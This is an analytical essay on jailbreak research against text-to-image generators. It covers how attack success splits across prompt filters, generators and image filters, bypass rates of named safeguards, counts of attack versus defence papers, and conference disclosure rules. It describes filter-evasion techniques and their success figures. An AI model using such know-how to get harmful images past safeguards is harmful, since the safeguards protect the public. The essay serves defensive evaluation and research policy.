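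### Why a success rate alone gives little to act on

An attack on a guarded generator has to get through three stages. Let $a$ be the share of adversarial prompts that pass the prompt filter, $h$ the share of those that lead to a prohibited image, and $m$ the share of these images that the image filter misses. The attack success rate is

$$S = a \times h \times m$$

A provider can lower $a$ with a better prompt filter, $h$ by changing the generator, and $m$ with a better image filter. A provider that knows only $S$ cannot tell which of these to work on.

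A bypass rate can overstate how often an attack produces unsafe images. *Mind the Gap* (2026) repeats Deng and Chen's attack on OpenAI's GPT-image-2. Moderation let 93.33% of the prompts through, but at most 2.22% produced an unsafe image on the first try. The paper's own new attack had the same bypass rate, though 22.22% of its prompts produced an unsafe image. The percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, of which 42 passed moderation in Deng and Chen's attack and at most one produced an unsafe image. With four tries per prompt, the success rate of Deng and Chen's attack rose to 2.22% or 13.33%, depending on which detector judged the images.

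A provider who saw only the 93% might make its prompt filter much stricter, but most of the prompts it then blocked would have produced harmless images. Deng and Chen had found a similar gap in the first version of their paper. There, 82.1% of prompts passed DALL·E 3's safeguards, but on a strict manual check only 18.9% of the images showed what the original request asked for.

Two systems can need different repairs even if an attack has the same success rate against both. In an invented example, an attacker sends each system 100 adversarial prompts, all of which would produce a prohibited image if nothing stopped them.

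| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the prompt filter | 35 | 5 |
| Stopped by the image filter | 5 | 35 |
| Prohibited images delivered | 60 | 60 |
| Delivered with a stricter prompt filter | 12 | 55 |
| Harmless requests blocked per 1,000, before | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked per 1,000, after | 20 | 200 |

In System A, most of the successful prompts score just below the prompt filter's threshold. Lowering the threshold stops 48 of the 60 and blocks ten more of every thousand harmless requests. In System B, adversarial and harmless prompts get similar scores, so the same change stops only five attacks and blocks 190 more of every thousand harmless requests. System B needs a better image filter instead. If the image filter caught 80 of the 95 prohibited images that reach it, only 15 would get through, and the prompt filter could stay as it is.

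An attack paper that reports only a 60% success rate for each of two systems does not help their operators choose defences. Results for commercial services often have this problem. Chen and colleagues report that 84% of 50 prompts succeeded against DALL·E 3, but they list both its text filter and its image filter as "unknown". DALL·E 3's images also matched the original requests less closely than those from the open generator FLUX.1. The earlier version of the paper suggests that DALL·E 3 may have additional defences that soften the pictures. If so, the safeguards partly worked in some of the attacks counted as successes.

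Mustafa and colleagues describe a moderation pipeline with several stages and suggest which kinds of prompt defeat each stage. But their pipeline is a general sketch, because the companies do not publish their designs, so the success rates cannot confirm these explanations. They judged success with public safety checkers and their own inspection, and acknowledge that these may not match the services' policies, so some of the pictures may not break the companies' rules. The rates also need some caution, since four of the 20 do not correspond to a whole number of successes in the stated 150 attempts.

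### What a defender can still use

Published attacks give defenders test cases even when the papers propose no defence. *GuardPaint* (2026), a defence paper, takes its test prompts from five published attacks, including DACA, PGJ and MMA-Diffusion. Chen and colleagues plan to release 200 of their own adversarial prompts together with prompts from seven earlier attacks. A developer could then compare a filter's performance on all of them without rerunning the attacks.

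Code is often more valuable than a fixed list of prompts, because developers can use it to generate new prompts for each test. This can be inexpensive. Deng and Chen calculated that a dollar paid for about 28 adversarial prompts with GPT-4 and up to 83 with a smaller model.

Material from attack papers can also become training data, and the retraining of AEIOU showed that even a small collection can help if its prompts beat the filter. Some rewritten prompts produce only harmless pictures. The 66,000 samples behind PromptTune partly avoid this problem, because each prompt either produced an image resembling the original request or was paired with one that did. An automatic score measured that resemblance, so a developer would still need people to check a sample for actual harm.

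A defender can also rank safeguards using papers that test several of them separately. The next table averages the bypass rates in the PromptTune paper over three sets of 100 sexual prompts. The last column is for an attacker who has trained the language model on the guarded system's responses.

| Safeguard | Original requests | LLM-written prompts | LLM-written prompts, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
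| Word list | 29% | 84% | 99% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 13% | 25% | 75% |
| CLIP-based image filter | 36% | 69% | 76% |

The text classifier is clearly the best of the three against an attacker who has never had access to the system, but it is no better than the image filter against one who has. A provider should therefore choose its filters based on the attacker it expects, and limit how much an attacker can learn from repeated attempts.

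Chen and colleagues found the same text classifier to be the most resistant of their six text filters, with a bypass rate of 31%. They also report that it misjudged 68.9% of literary descriptions, but that figure is so close to the 69% of adversarial prompts it blocked that it may not be a separate measurement of harmless text. However, the classifier also blocked many harmless prompts in *JailbreakDiffBench* and in tests by Qi and colleagues. It ranks high partly because it blocks too many prompts of all kinds, which a defender cannot tell from the attack results alone.

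A similar warning applies to MACE, a concept-erasure method. In the PromptTune paper, images from a model protected by MACE matched the original requests slightly less well when a language model had reworded those requests (average CLIP score 0.224, compared with 0.234 for the unchanged requests). The paper takes this as a sign that such methods are more robust against attackers without access to the model. But MACE also scored poorly on harmless prompts in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, so part of its apparent robustness may come from following all prompts less closely.

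Sometimes the results are clear enough to justify no longer using a safeguard for a particular purpose. The image filter in PromptTune's tests let through all 100 requests for bloody or violent pictures before anyone had reworded them, presumably because its developers had trained it to recognise sexual images. Because the test used only 100 prompts, the filter's true detection rate could be as high as about 3%, but a provider relying on it to block violence would still need another filter. The case for dropping the word list is weaker because, although it stops hardly any prompts written by a trained language model, it blocks about 71% of plain sexual requests and costs almost nothing to run.

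Attack papers can also reveal weaknesses that several safeguards share. Chen and colleagues prepared prompts against each of three language-model filters (ShieldLM, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3), then tried them on the other two, where between 80% and 97% passed. A provider that runs two of these filters in a row therefore gains much less protection from the second than it would if the filters failed independently, and would probably do better to combine one with a different kind of check.

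Defenders can use the number of attempts an attack needs to set account limits. OptJail needed 8.5 attempts on average for each prompt that passed ShieldLM, so a service that suspended accounts after three blocked prompts would often interrupt it. For the DALL·E 3 test, though, Chen and colleagues prepared the prompts on an open model and submitted only the finished versions, so account limits would have made little difference.

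### What makes an attack paper useful to defenders

A defender can do most with an attack paper that provides:

- results for each safeguard separately, and for the generator with no safeguards;
- the share of attempts that ended in a prohibited image, alongside the share that passed the filters;
- the success rate at several filter thresholds, with the share of harmless requests blocked at each;
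- the number of attempts per success, and what the attacker saw after each attempt;
- the date of the test and the version of the service;
- prompts labelled by the images they produced, or code for making new ones, on terms that developers of defences can meet;
- any countermeasures that failed.

The PromptTune paper and Chen and colleagues come closest, because they tested public filters one at a time. Researchers can measure such a filter's false positives fairly easily by running a few thousand harmless prompts through it at each threshold. They cannot do this for a closed service whose layers they cannot see, so the company has to supply the missing figures, as OpenAI did when it published separate detection rates for the prompt and image checks in ChatGPT Images 2.0.

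### An attack and a defence from the same group

A paper without a defence section may still come from people who work on defences. In 2024, Yijun Yang, Ruiyuan Gao and Qiang Xu published both the attack MMA-Diffusion and, with partly different co-authors, the defence GuardT2I. The attack appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR and the defence at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Similarly, Yuchen Yang, a co-author of PromptTune, also worked on SafeGen, one of the internal defences that PromptTune attacks.

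Yang and colleagues knew the MMA-Diffusion attack well, so they could adapt it thoroughly to test the later defence, GuardT2I. That familiarity is also a reason for caution, since most of GuardT2I's lead over OpenAI's moderation service came from the MMA-Diffusion prompts.

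## Why attack papers leave defences out: a count of the research and its explanations

The four attack papers compared above suggest countermeasures but hardly test them, and four papers are too few to show whether this is usual. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Youqian Zhang (2026) counted more than a thousand papers on the security of AI systems and found more about attacks than about defences. Zhang also proposes reasons for the imbalance, but supports them with argument and examples rather than a survey of researchers' motives.

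### What the counts show

Zhang began with 16 systematisation papers, surveys that organise research on a fairly mature topic, and manually sorted the works they cited. A work counted as an attack paper if it mainly found, demonstrated, improved or evaluated a way to exploit a weakness. It counted as a defence paper if it mainly prevented, detected or reduced such attacks, or certified a system against them. Zhang classified papers that did both by their main contribution, and left out benchmarks, datasets, surveys and papers where neither side dominated.

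Two other teams counted conference papers instead of relying on citations. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) covers 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) covers two of those conferences in 2023 and counts only papers on evasion, meaning attacks that alter an input so that a trained model misjudges it. It treats jailbreaking as a new form of evasion.

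| Sample | Attack papers | Defence papers | Attack papers per defence paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, all papers | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| Zhang, security venues | 189 | 90 | 2.10 |
| Zhang, AI venues | 332 | 297 | 1.12 |
| Zhang, preprints and other venues | 123 | 131 | 0.94 |
| Apruzzese and colleagues, four security conferences | 64 | 24 | 2.67 |
| Eykholt and colleagues, evasion at two security conferences | 21 | 4 | 5.25 |

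The figures for preprints and other venues are Zhang's totals minus those for the security and AI venues. Security venues in the sample have clearly more attack papers than defence papers, while the balance elsewhere is close to even. The two direct counts also found more attack papers, so Zhang's choice of surveys is unlikely to be the only reason for the imbalance at security venues.

The ratio of attack papers to defence papers in Zhang's sample varies greatly between AI venues. It is slightly below 1 at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, which cover AI or machine learning in general. At the computer vision conferences, it is 4.64 for CVPR, 10 for ICCV and 17 for ECCV. The highest ratios probably rest on very few defence papers. If ECCV's came from 17 attack papers and one defence paper, a second defence paper would halve the ratio.

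Vision conferences are a natural place for work on image generators, but Zhang attributes these conferences' ratios to an older line of research, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. MMA-Diffusion, an attack published at CVPR, and GuardT2I, a defence published at NeurIPS, fit the pattern, but two papers are weak evidence for it.

### How much the ratio depends on the sample

A survey's topic affects how many attacks and defences it cites. With duplicates included, the 16 systematisation papers cite 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. One of them, on attacks against models whose workings the attacker cannot see, cites 172 attack papers and five defence papers, and leaving it out lowers the ratio to 1.10. Another, on mathematical guarantees of robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers, and leaving it out raises the ratio to 1.92.

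The overall figure of 1.24 therefore reflects the choice of topics as much as the field. The direction of the imbalance is more reliable, since 12 of the 16 papers in Zhang's list cite more attacks than defences (the text gives 11), and the median ratio is 1.8.

Zhang also reports an average of 2.15 attack papers per defence paper across 21 further surveys, although only 15 of them supplied a ratio. Averaging ratios exaggerates the imbalance. If one survey cites twice as many attack papers as defence papers and another of the same size cites half as many, the two cite equal numbers overall, but their average ratio is 1.25. Adding up the papers in the 15 surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, a ratio of 1.68. The average also omits a survey on machine unlearning, the field that includes concept erasure. That survey cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers, and including it would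 lower the combined ratio to 1.45.

None of these surveys is devoted to jailbreaks of image generators. The closest ones cover jailbreaks of language models, and the ratios in three of them range from 0.81 to 1.77 to 5.13. A systematisation paper on jailbreak defences cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers. The data therefore do not establish that attack papers consistently outnumber defence papers in jailbreak research.

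Surveys of diffusion models offer judgements instead of counts. *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) concludes that countermeasures are still limited. A survey of text-to-image models by Zhang and colleagues, from the same year, describes a marked increase in research on both attacks and defences. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) says that attacks are multiplying while defences are few, but it bases this on the only four defences it discusses for text and multimodal models.

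### Proving an attack and proving a defence

One of Zhang's explanations is that a defence paper has more to prove. Let $S(p) = 1$ if prompt $p$ gets a prohibited image past the safeguards, and $S(p) = 0$ if it does not. If $A$ is the set of all prompts an attacker could write, the two claims are

$$\text{attack: } \exists\, p \in A,\; S(p) = 1 \qquad \text{defence: } \forall\, p \in A,\; S(p) = 0$$

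Researchers can prove that an attack works with a single image from one successful prompt, but no finite number of tests can prove that a defence blocks every jailbreak prompt. Tests can only put an upper limit on the defence's failure rate, and that limit holds only for prompts of the same kind as those tested.

The difficulty predates image generators. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) pointed out that a secure model must give good outputs for every possible input, although models work well on only a small fraction of them. They compared defence to whack-a-mole, because a model trained to resist one-step attacks, which need little computation, usually still failed against attacks that used more. AdvUnlearn, which trains on adversarial prefixes, similarly resists fluent prompts less well.

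In practice, attack papers on image generators report a success rate over many prompts, not a single success, and an imperfect defence can still be published. SafeGuider appeared at a leading security conference although some adversarial prompts got past it. But a defence paper also has to show that harmless requests still work, which an attack paper can leave out.

Eykholt and colleagues argue that the standards for attacks are too low. Their example is a 2023 attack on software that looks for improper access to hospital records. In one version, the attacker, a doctor or nurse, knows only part of the access log, but that part contains about 24,700 requests from one week. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in that time. Tests of image generators that ignore account suspensions similarly favour the attacker.

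They also show that a defence can be useful even if an attacker can get around it. They tested a detector that compares each new query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if it nearly matches one of them. The detector stopped an optimisation attack on an image classifier in 93 of 100 trials and raised no false alarms on 10,000 ordinary test images. When the attacker sent 35 harmless queries between attempts, the number of successful attacks rose from seven to 25, and with longer gaps nearly all succeeded. To evade the detector, the attacker therefore had to send many more queries, which takes time and money. The same detector would probably miss most LLM-written image prompts, since successive versions may have few words in common.

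### Novelty, broken defences and cost

Zhang also argues that attacks are easier to present as novel. A researcher can apply a known technique to a new system and report that the system fails, and every new image generator provides another target. *Mind the Gap*, for instance, applied Deng and Chen's attack to GPT-image-2. A defence can also be moved to a new generator, as TEA was, but its developers then have to show again that it leaves harmless images intact. Apruzzese and colleagues agree that people usually see attack papers as more novel, though they did not measure this. Zhang adds that the failure of a trusted system makes a clearer story than a gradual improvement in security. This is plausible, but testing it would require reviewers' scores, which Zhang did not examine.

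Defences also risk losing their value soon after publication. Eykholt and colleagues trace much of the scepticism about defences to Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who showed in 2018 that most proposed evasion defences only hid the gradients attackers use and were easy to bypass. SafeGuider had a milder setback when a rival team's fluent prompts did much better against it than its developers' own adaptive attack. Publishing an attack is safer, because the result remains true of the version tested even after the company fixes the problem.

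This cycle affects the counts as well as the incentives, because a paper that breaks a published defence counts as an attack paper, and one defence can lead to several. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. Some of the surplus attack papers may therefore be tests of defences, and defenders can learn from these which methods to avoid.

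Zhang's explanations also include the cost of defences. Researchers can copy a neural network by taking physical measurements of the chip it runs on, using equipment that is easy to buy, but preventing this may require new hardware. The difference is smaller for image generators, but an adversarial prompt can cost a few cents, while AdvUnlearn took most of a day to train. However, TEA now trains in seconds and VALOR needs no training, so computing cost is a weak reason for testing no defence, though a better one for not building a defence that is ready for a commercial service.

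For closed services, access is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Outside researchers can't add a filter to DALL·E 3 or see which of its safeguards failed. Apruzzese and colleagues describe the same problem with an attack on Google Translate, where outsiders could not tell whether the fault lay in the translation model or in an earlier processing step. This helps explain why papers on commercial generators often end with suggestions, but not why papers that also attack open models, as Chen and colleagues did with FLUX.1, don't try a countermeasure on those models.

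Many working defences may never appear in papers because companies keep them private. Facebook is a partial exception. Apruzzese and colleagues, including a Meta employee, published an outline of its protection against spam. The system checks whether an action is automated, then whether the account is fake or stolen, then whether its behaviour is unusual. The content classifier, which is the part research papers usually attack, runs only after these checks. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Among image services, OpenAI has disclosed some detection rates but Google DeepMind has not. The public record therefore leaves out some defensive work, and people outside the companies can't tell how much.

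### Whether reviewers reject defences on suspicion

Eykholt and colleagues make the stronger claim that reviewers often suspect, even without evidence, that a defence was not tested enough, and reject it because some adaptive attack might break it. Researchers cannot answer this objection if nobody specifies the attack, and they have little time for new experiments before the decision.

Eykholt and colleagues give two examples, both papers that the ICLR conference rejected in 2020. A reviewer of the first paper thought its defence was a clever way of hiding gradients, which made attacks harder to design but didn't make the model truly robust. A reviewer of the second asked for adaptive tests. Its authors replied that they had already run some and asked how to design a stronger one, but received no answer. Eykholt and colleagues do not judge whether either defence worked.

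Two rejections show that such reviews happen, but are too few to show that they are common. ICLR is also an awkward source of examples, because defence papers slightly outnumber attack papers there in Zhang's sample. The ratios at security conferences don't settle the matter either, because these conferences may receive more attack papers. A proper test would compare acceptance rates for attack and defence submissions of similar quality. The reviewers also had some reason for suspicion, because many defences had failed against attacks that their developers had not anticipated.

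Apruzzese and colleagues make a complaint that is narrower and easier to justify. They consider it unfair to reject a defence only because it assumes an attacker with incomplete knowledge, if such attackers are likely in practice. Someone who types prompts into a commercial image service sees only refusals and pictures, so a defence that works against them is useful even if someone with the model's weights could break it.

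### Whether the imbalance is a problem

A young field may need more attack papers than defence papers, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and defences built too early may address the wrong threat. Zhang takes this objection seriously but replies that some areas, such as adversarial examples, have had years of attack research. If the gap were only due to early exploration, Zhang argues, it should have shrunk as the field matured. But it opened around 2016 and widened between 2017 and 2022. It appears to narrow after that, though Zhang warns that surveys have not yet had time to cite the latest papers.

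The argument from timing is weaker than it looks, because Zhang describes the difference between the yearly numbers of attack and defence papers, which can grow just because the field does. If attack papers rise from 20 to 60 a year and defence papers from 10 to 30, the difference grows from 10 to 30, but there are still twice as many attack papers as defence papers. The difference can also grow because new kinds of AI system create new threats to map.

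The objection still partly holds for image generators. LLM-written jailbreaks date only from about 2023, and *JailbreakDiffBench* showed as late as 2025 that most of the images these prompts got past its filters were harmless. But that finding came from more careful measurement, and another paper reporting only a high bypass rate would add little. Zhang accepts a moderate version of the objection, that some areas still need mainly attack research while others now need better defences.

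Another objection is that enough defences exist already and organisations fail to use them. Defences can slow a system down, make it less accurate or require changes to how a company works. Raff, Benaroch and Farris go further in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* and argue that most companies should not build attack-resistant models. Training one can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs.

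They support this with a simple model of costs. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model and $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. An error costs $c_n$ on an ordinary input and $c_a$ on an attack. Leaving aside the cost of training, their model implies that a robust version is worthwhile only if it loses less accuracy than

$$z = \frac{p\,c_a\,A}{(1-p)\,c_n + p\,c_a}$$

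Suppose the ordinary model is right 95% of the time and one input in 1,000 is an attack. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the robust model can lose only about 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. If an error on an attack does 100 times as much harm, it can lose up to 8.6 points. Most companies may be closer to the first case, but a public image generator is probably closer to the second, because anyone can attack it and one convincing fake can do far more harm than one wrongly refused picture.

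Evidence from practice suggests that sophisticated attacks are not always the main concern. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the July 2022 records of a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. They looked through 4,600 pages that had confused the detector until they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to evade it. These relied on simple tricks such as blurring or cropping a logo or leaving out the company's name, and the team found no clear sign of the optimisation methods common in research. Jailbreaks written by people or chatbots are similarly easy to make, so the finding supports testing image generators on fluent prompts more than it supports ignoring attacks.

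Zhang agrees that adoption may be the bottleneck in some areas and widens the proposal to include engineering, maintenance and ways for companies to share what they learn. But Zhang argues that private solutions cannot replace public research, because other people cannot check them or build on them. Image generators seem to need both public research and work on adoption. Many public defences exist, but their tests give a provider little basis for choosing among them.

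### What a ratio of papers cannot measure

Zhang acknowledges that citations in surveys reflect how survey authors see the field, not everything it has produced. The ratio of attack papers to defence papers also doesn't measure how many attack papers leave out a defence. Zhang labels each paper by its main contribution, so an attack paper with a well-tested countermeasure usually counts the same as one with none.

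The closest evidence on how often attack papers leave out defences is a remark by Apruzzese and colleagues that most of the attack papers in their sample also discuss some countermeasures. They give no number and do not separate discussion from testing, and their sample predates LLM-written prompts for image generators. Still, their remark suggests that attack papers that never mention a defence may be less common than those that mention one without testing it.

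Direct evidence about motives is even scarcer. Carlini writes that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys solving puzzles, and because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken". Neither reason depends on reviewers or on the effort of building a defence. He is one unusually prolific researcher, so his account doesn't show why others attack systems, but it raises the possibility that some people specialise in attacks and leave defences to colleagues with different skills.

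To find out how often attack papers on image generators omit defences, someone would have to collect all such papers from a fixed period and record whether each proposes no countermeasure, suggests one, tests one, or tests one against an attacker who adapts to it. Interviews with the authors could then show whether lack of access, cost, expected reviews or personal interest best explains the omissions.

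## Should an attack paper have to include a defence?

Conferences could make attack papers more useful to defenders by refusing those that lack a defence. Javier Rando, first author of the position paper on why jailbreak defences are hard to test, instead argues that researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. He makes this argument in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 essay on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

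### Which attack papers are worth writing

Rando compares jailbreak research to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which teams competed for slightly higher scores. He complains that many papers take models everyone knows are vulnerable and raise the success rate by a few points. As evidence that such gains matter little, he notes that researchers still test language models with GCG, an early attack that optimises strings of text, rather than its marginally stronger successors.

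In Rando's view, a jailbreak paper belongs at a main conference if it breaks a system that its developers call robust or reveals a new kind of weakness. Attacks on new types of model, such as agents or models that combine text with images, also qualify. The prompts should violate the rules that developers trained the model to follow, because otherwise the finding may not apply elsewhere. Another fictional scenario or another way of encoding a request is not enough. Rando also warns against an endless cycle of patching and re-breaking. If a developer blocks one attack and a small variation gets through, a paper about the variation adds little, because researchers already know that such patches don't fix the underlying weakness.

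Rando reports several objections from colleagues. Some argue that researchers judge the importance of their own work badly, so reviewers should share the task, and he accepts this. Some argue that incremental papers draw people into the field and build up knowledge. He largely agrees, but would rather see newcomers work on more promising problems. Others point out that deployed systems are becoming harder to break. He credits most of this progress to closed services with many components, and cautions that a determined attacker can still break all of them, while outsiders find it increasingly difficult to study why.

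Rando wants attacks that teach something new and defences that survive strict tests, but this does not amount to asking for a defence in every attack paper. By his standards, an attack paper can be excellent without a defence, and one that teaches nothing new is still weak if it includes one.

He writes about language models, but his warning about small variations applies equally to image generators. Having a language model rewrite image requests was new when Deng and Chen published DACA in 2023, but a paper in 2026 needs more than another way to rewrite them. AdvUnlearn and SafeGuider are good targets because their developers published robustness figures that an attack can test, whereas there is no such claim to test for an unfiltered copy of Stable Diffusion.

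Repeating an old attack can be more informative for image generators than Rando's essay suggests, because a prompt may pass every filter and still produce a harmless picture. *Mind the Gap* found this when it reran DACA on a newer generator. Relying on one familiar attack is also riskier for image generators. The adaptive tests of GuardT2I, SafeGuider and AEIOU all used the optimiser MMA-Diffusion, so these filters need testing against fluent prose far more than against a stronger optimiser.

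### Arguments for a requirement

Publishing an attack helps attackers immediately, while defenders need time to respond. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security company Rapid7 on widely exploited software flaws, which found that attackers used more than half of them within a day of disclosure. A weakness in a model may stay open for longer than an ordinary software bug, because no single line of code will fix it and retraining can be too expensive. Lent and colleagues therefore urge researchers to provide workable defences for the most vulnerable situations, although they do not ask for one in every paper.

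The argument for requiring a defence is stronger when a paper adds more to what attackers can already do. People who can get restricted images with everyday language, as Mustafa and colleagues did, have little need for a research paper. But an automated attack saves its users the trial and error, so the argument is strongest for papers that release working tools against a service in use.

Attack researchers are also better placed to build a defence than anyone who takes up the problem later. They have the prompts that worked and those that failed, and they know how many attempts each one took. The retraining of AEIOU showed that a few successful prompts can be enough to repair a filter, but an outsider would have to reproduce the attack to get them.

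Testing even a simple countermeasure can help an operator decide what to try first, as with the added instructions in *Chain-of-Jailbreak*, or what to skip, as with Deng and Chen's failed attempt.

### What forced defences would look like

The main argument against a requirement is that it would produce many weak defences. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, Carlini (2020) describes how he and three colleagues examined 13 published defences for image classifiers and broke all of them. Ten of the 13 teams had attacked their own defence using knowledge of how it worked, but their attacks were too weak. Many of the defences only hid the gradients that attackers use, a flaw Carlini had helped expose in 2018. Some teams wrongly argued, at length, that their defences avoided this flaw.

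Carlini blames incentives as well as the difficulty of the task. Someone who has spent six months building a defence gains nothing by breaking it, because conferences rarely accept negative results. Requiring attack papers to include a successful defence would give attack researchers the same incentive. They could satisfy the rule by blocking their own attack once, and testing the defence against a stronger version of the attack would only endanger the paper.

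Reviewers might not notice. In 2020, Carlini put the number of defences submitted to each of the three leading machine-learning conferences at 50 to 100, with too few qualified people to check them. Suppose a conference receives 75, and each has a 5% chance of reaching no qualified reviewer. The probability that at least one escapes proper scrutiny is

$$1 - 0.95^{75} \approx 0.98$$

and the expected number is about four. If 75 attack papers also had to contain defences, the expected number would double to about eight, unless the conference found more experts.

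In a later case, reviewers for a leading security conference missed an impossible result in a defence they accepted, as Carlini (2024) showed in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. The defence's developers reported an accuracy above 60% on handwritten digits even when an attacker could change every pixel by up to half of its full range. An attacker with that much freedom can turn every picture into the same grey square. Because there are ten digits, no classifier can then do better than about 10%.

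Carlini changed one line of the evaluation code and the accuracy fell to zero. The developers then added a component that their paper had not described, and he broke the new version with another one-line change. A third version failed just as easily. The reviewers had missed an impossible number in a paper entirely about the defence, and they would probably give less attention to a defence near the end of an attack paper.

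Carlini's examples come from classifiers attacked with tiny changes to pixels, so the technical flaw does not carry over directly. A language model that rewords a request needs no gradients, so a defence that hides them would not slow it down. But false assurance is just as possible for image generators. A filter that has learned the style of one attacking language model could stop every prompt in the paper and still fail against prompts written by another model. An operator who trusted the reported figure might relax other safeguards.

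Attacks and defences also require different skills. Building a filter takes labelled data, realistic harmless traffic and some understanding of what users will tolerate, none of which an attacker needs. Even Yang and colleagues, who developed both, published their attack, MMA-Diffusion, and their defence, GuardT2I, separately. Strictly requiring a defence would also exclude most research on commercial services, since outsiders cannot install one in DALL·E 3 or Gemini.

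An accurate attack is useful even without a proposed defence. Jin and colleagues compared safeguards in *JailbreakDiffBench* by running published attacks against them, which did not require the original papers to have proposed defences.

These objections are strong reasons not to require a working defence, but much weaker reasons not to require a test of a simple countermeasure, with the result published whether it is good or bad. The attack is the paper's main finding, so a failed countermeasure does not threaten publication and may even strengthen the paper's case. Researchers might choose a weak countermeasure so that it fails, but reviewers can discourage this by asking for a test of the one an operator would try first.

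### A middle course

Researchers can give defenders some of what they need through the way they publish an attack. In computer security, they usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately, gives it time to respond, and then publishes the flaw with advice for the people it affects. Lent and colleagues recommend contacting companies 60 to 90 days before publication and saying so in the paper. They give the example of Carlini and several co-authors, who found a way to extract part of a commercial language model, reported it to OpenAI, and released their paper after the company had acted.

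A hosted image service should be able to retrain a small filter in two or three months, though perhaps not to retrain and retest the generator. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can repair their copies. Researchers can still warn websites that run the model, and Lent and colleagues suggest emailing its developers or reporting the problem on the page that hosts it. They also point out that a script can run an attack on 20 models overnight, but contacting 20 organisations and following up their replies takes human effort.

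Deciding what to release is harder. Keeping everything secret protects people less than it seems to, because criminals will find time to recreate an attack and busy defenders often will not. Lent and colleagues therefore favour releasing code where appropriate, and ask researchers who withhold it to explain why. Chen and colleagues plan to share prompts only with researchers who sign an agreement, which is a reasonable compromise for material that works against current services. But someone must decide who counts as a defender, and a small developer without a university address may have trouble getting access.

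A paper should also identify the safeguard that failed, or admit that the service's design makes this impossible to tell.

The remaining step is to test the obvious fix. For an attack on a text filter, that might mean a stricter threshold or retraining on some of the successful prompts. The researchers would report how many new attacks still succeed and how many harmless requests the fix blocks, then let the attacker adapt to it. Checking for false positives can take very little time. At 31 milliseconds per prompt, the slowest of the small classifiers in *JailbreakDiffBench* would check 1,000 harmless prompts in about half a minute. Researchers who attack a closed service could run the same test on an open generator with a public filter, as long as they do not present the result as evidence about the service.

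### What conferences require

USENIX Security, NeurIPS and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) all have rules related to these questions, but none requires a defence.

USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026), for the August 2026 security symposium, is the strictest on disclosure. USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they discover it, because attackers may find it independently. It may reject a submission if the researchers delayed without convincing reasons. Researchers must also state whom they told and what happened as a result. A team that spent months building a defence before reporting the vulnerability could therefore break the rules, so a defence requirement would have to let researchers disclose before the defence is ready.

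USENIX required an ethics appendix for 2026, in which authors had to consider everyone whom the research or its publication might affect, including their own team. Research on image jailbreaks can affect the team because somebody usually has to look at the violent or sexual pictures to label them. USENIX also required authors to share code and data with reviewers, but allowed exceptions, for instance where attackers could use the material before defenders had protections in place. ACM CCS, where SafeGuider appeared, refers authors to the same ethics policy in its 2026 template.

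USENIX has since loosened these rules. Its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July for the 2027 symposium, strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one. Reviewers still assess ethics and can reject a paper on those grounds. The new ethics section does not repeat the disclosure rule and only encourages authors to consult the 2026 guidelines.

The compulsory paper checklist in NeurIPS (2026) says that authors whose work could harm society "could also discuss possible mitigation strategies", such as providing defences in addition to attacks. The equivalent passage in NeurIPS (2022) used "should", so the advice has become weaker. Answering "No" to a checklist question is generally not a reason for rejection.

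The code of ethics in the NeurIPS (2026) handbook goes further. Authors who expose a vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, and researchers whose work could open security holes should take concrete steps to "recommend or implement" protections. Because recommending protections is enough, a paper that ends with untested suggestions complies. Enforcement also depends on the main reviewers noticing a problem. When NeurIPS (2026) recruited ethics reviewers in May, it explained that they mainly see papers the main reviewers have flagged, and that acceptance depends only on the main reviews.

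ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the ACL's conferences, asks authors whether they discussed the risks of their work. It advises them to consider citing earlier research on ways to reduce those risks, including defences presented alongside attacks. One sentence with a reference would be enough. Authors may answer "No" if they justify it, but the organisers reject submissions that systematically leave out explanations. The *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* tell reviewers that a missing ethics section is not by itself a reason to send a paper for full ethics review.

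### What researchers do under such rules

Lent and colleagues examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published between 2019 and 2024. They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of them, and no authors said they had notified a company before publication. About 36% of the papers had no usable code, counting those with broken links or empty repositories.

The absence of any reported disclosure has some innocent explanations. Many of the papers tested attacks on old or specially trained models, so there was no obvious service to protect, and some researchers may have contacted a company without reporting it. But papers that tested newer commercial models did not mention disclosure either. The sample includes defence papers as well as attacks and contains no survey of image generators, so its percentages cannot be applied to research on image generators. Of the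 four image attack papers compared earlier, one reported notifying companies and two reported plans to do so.

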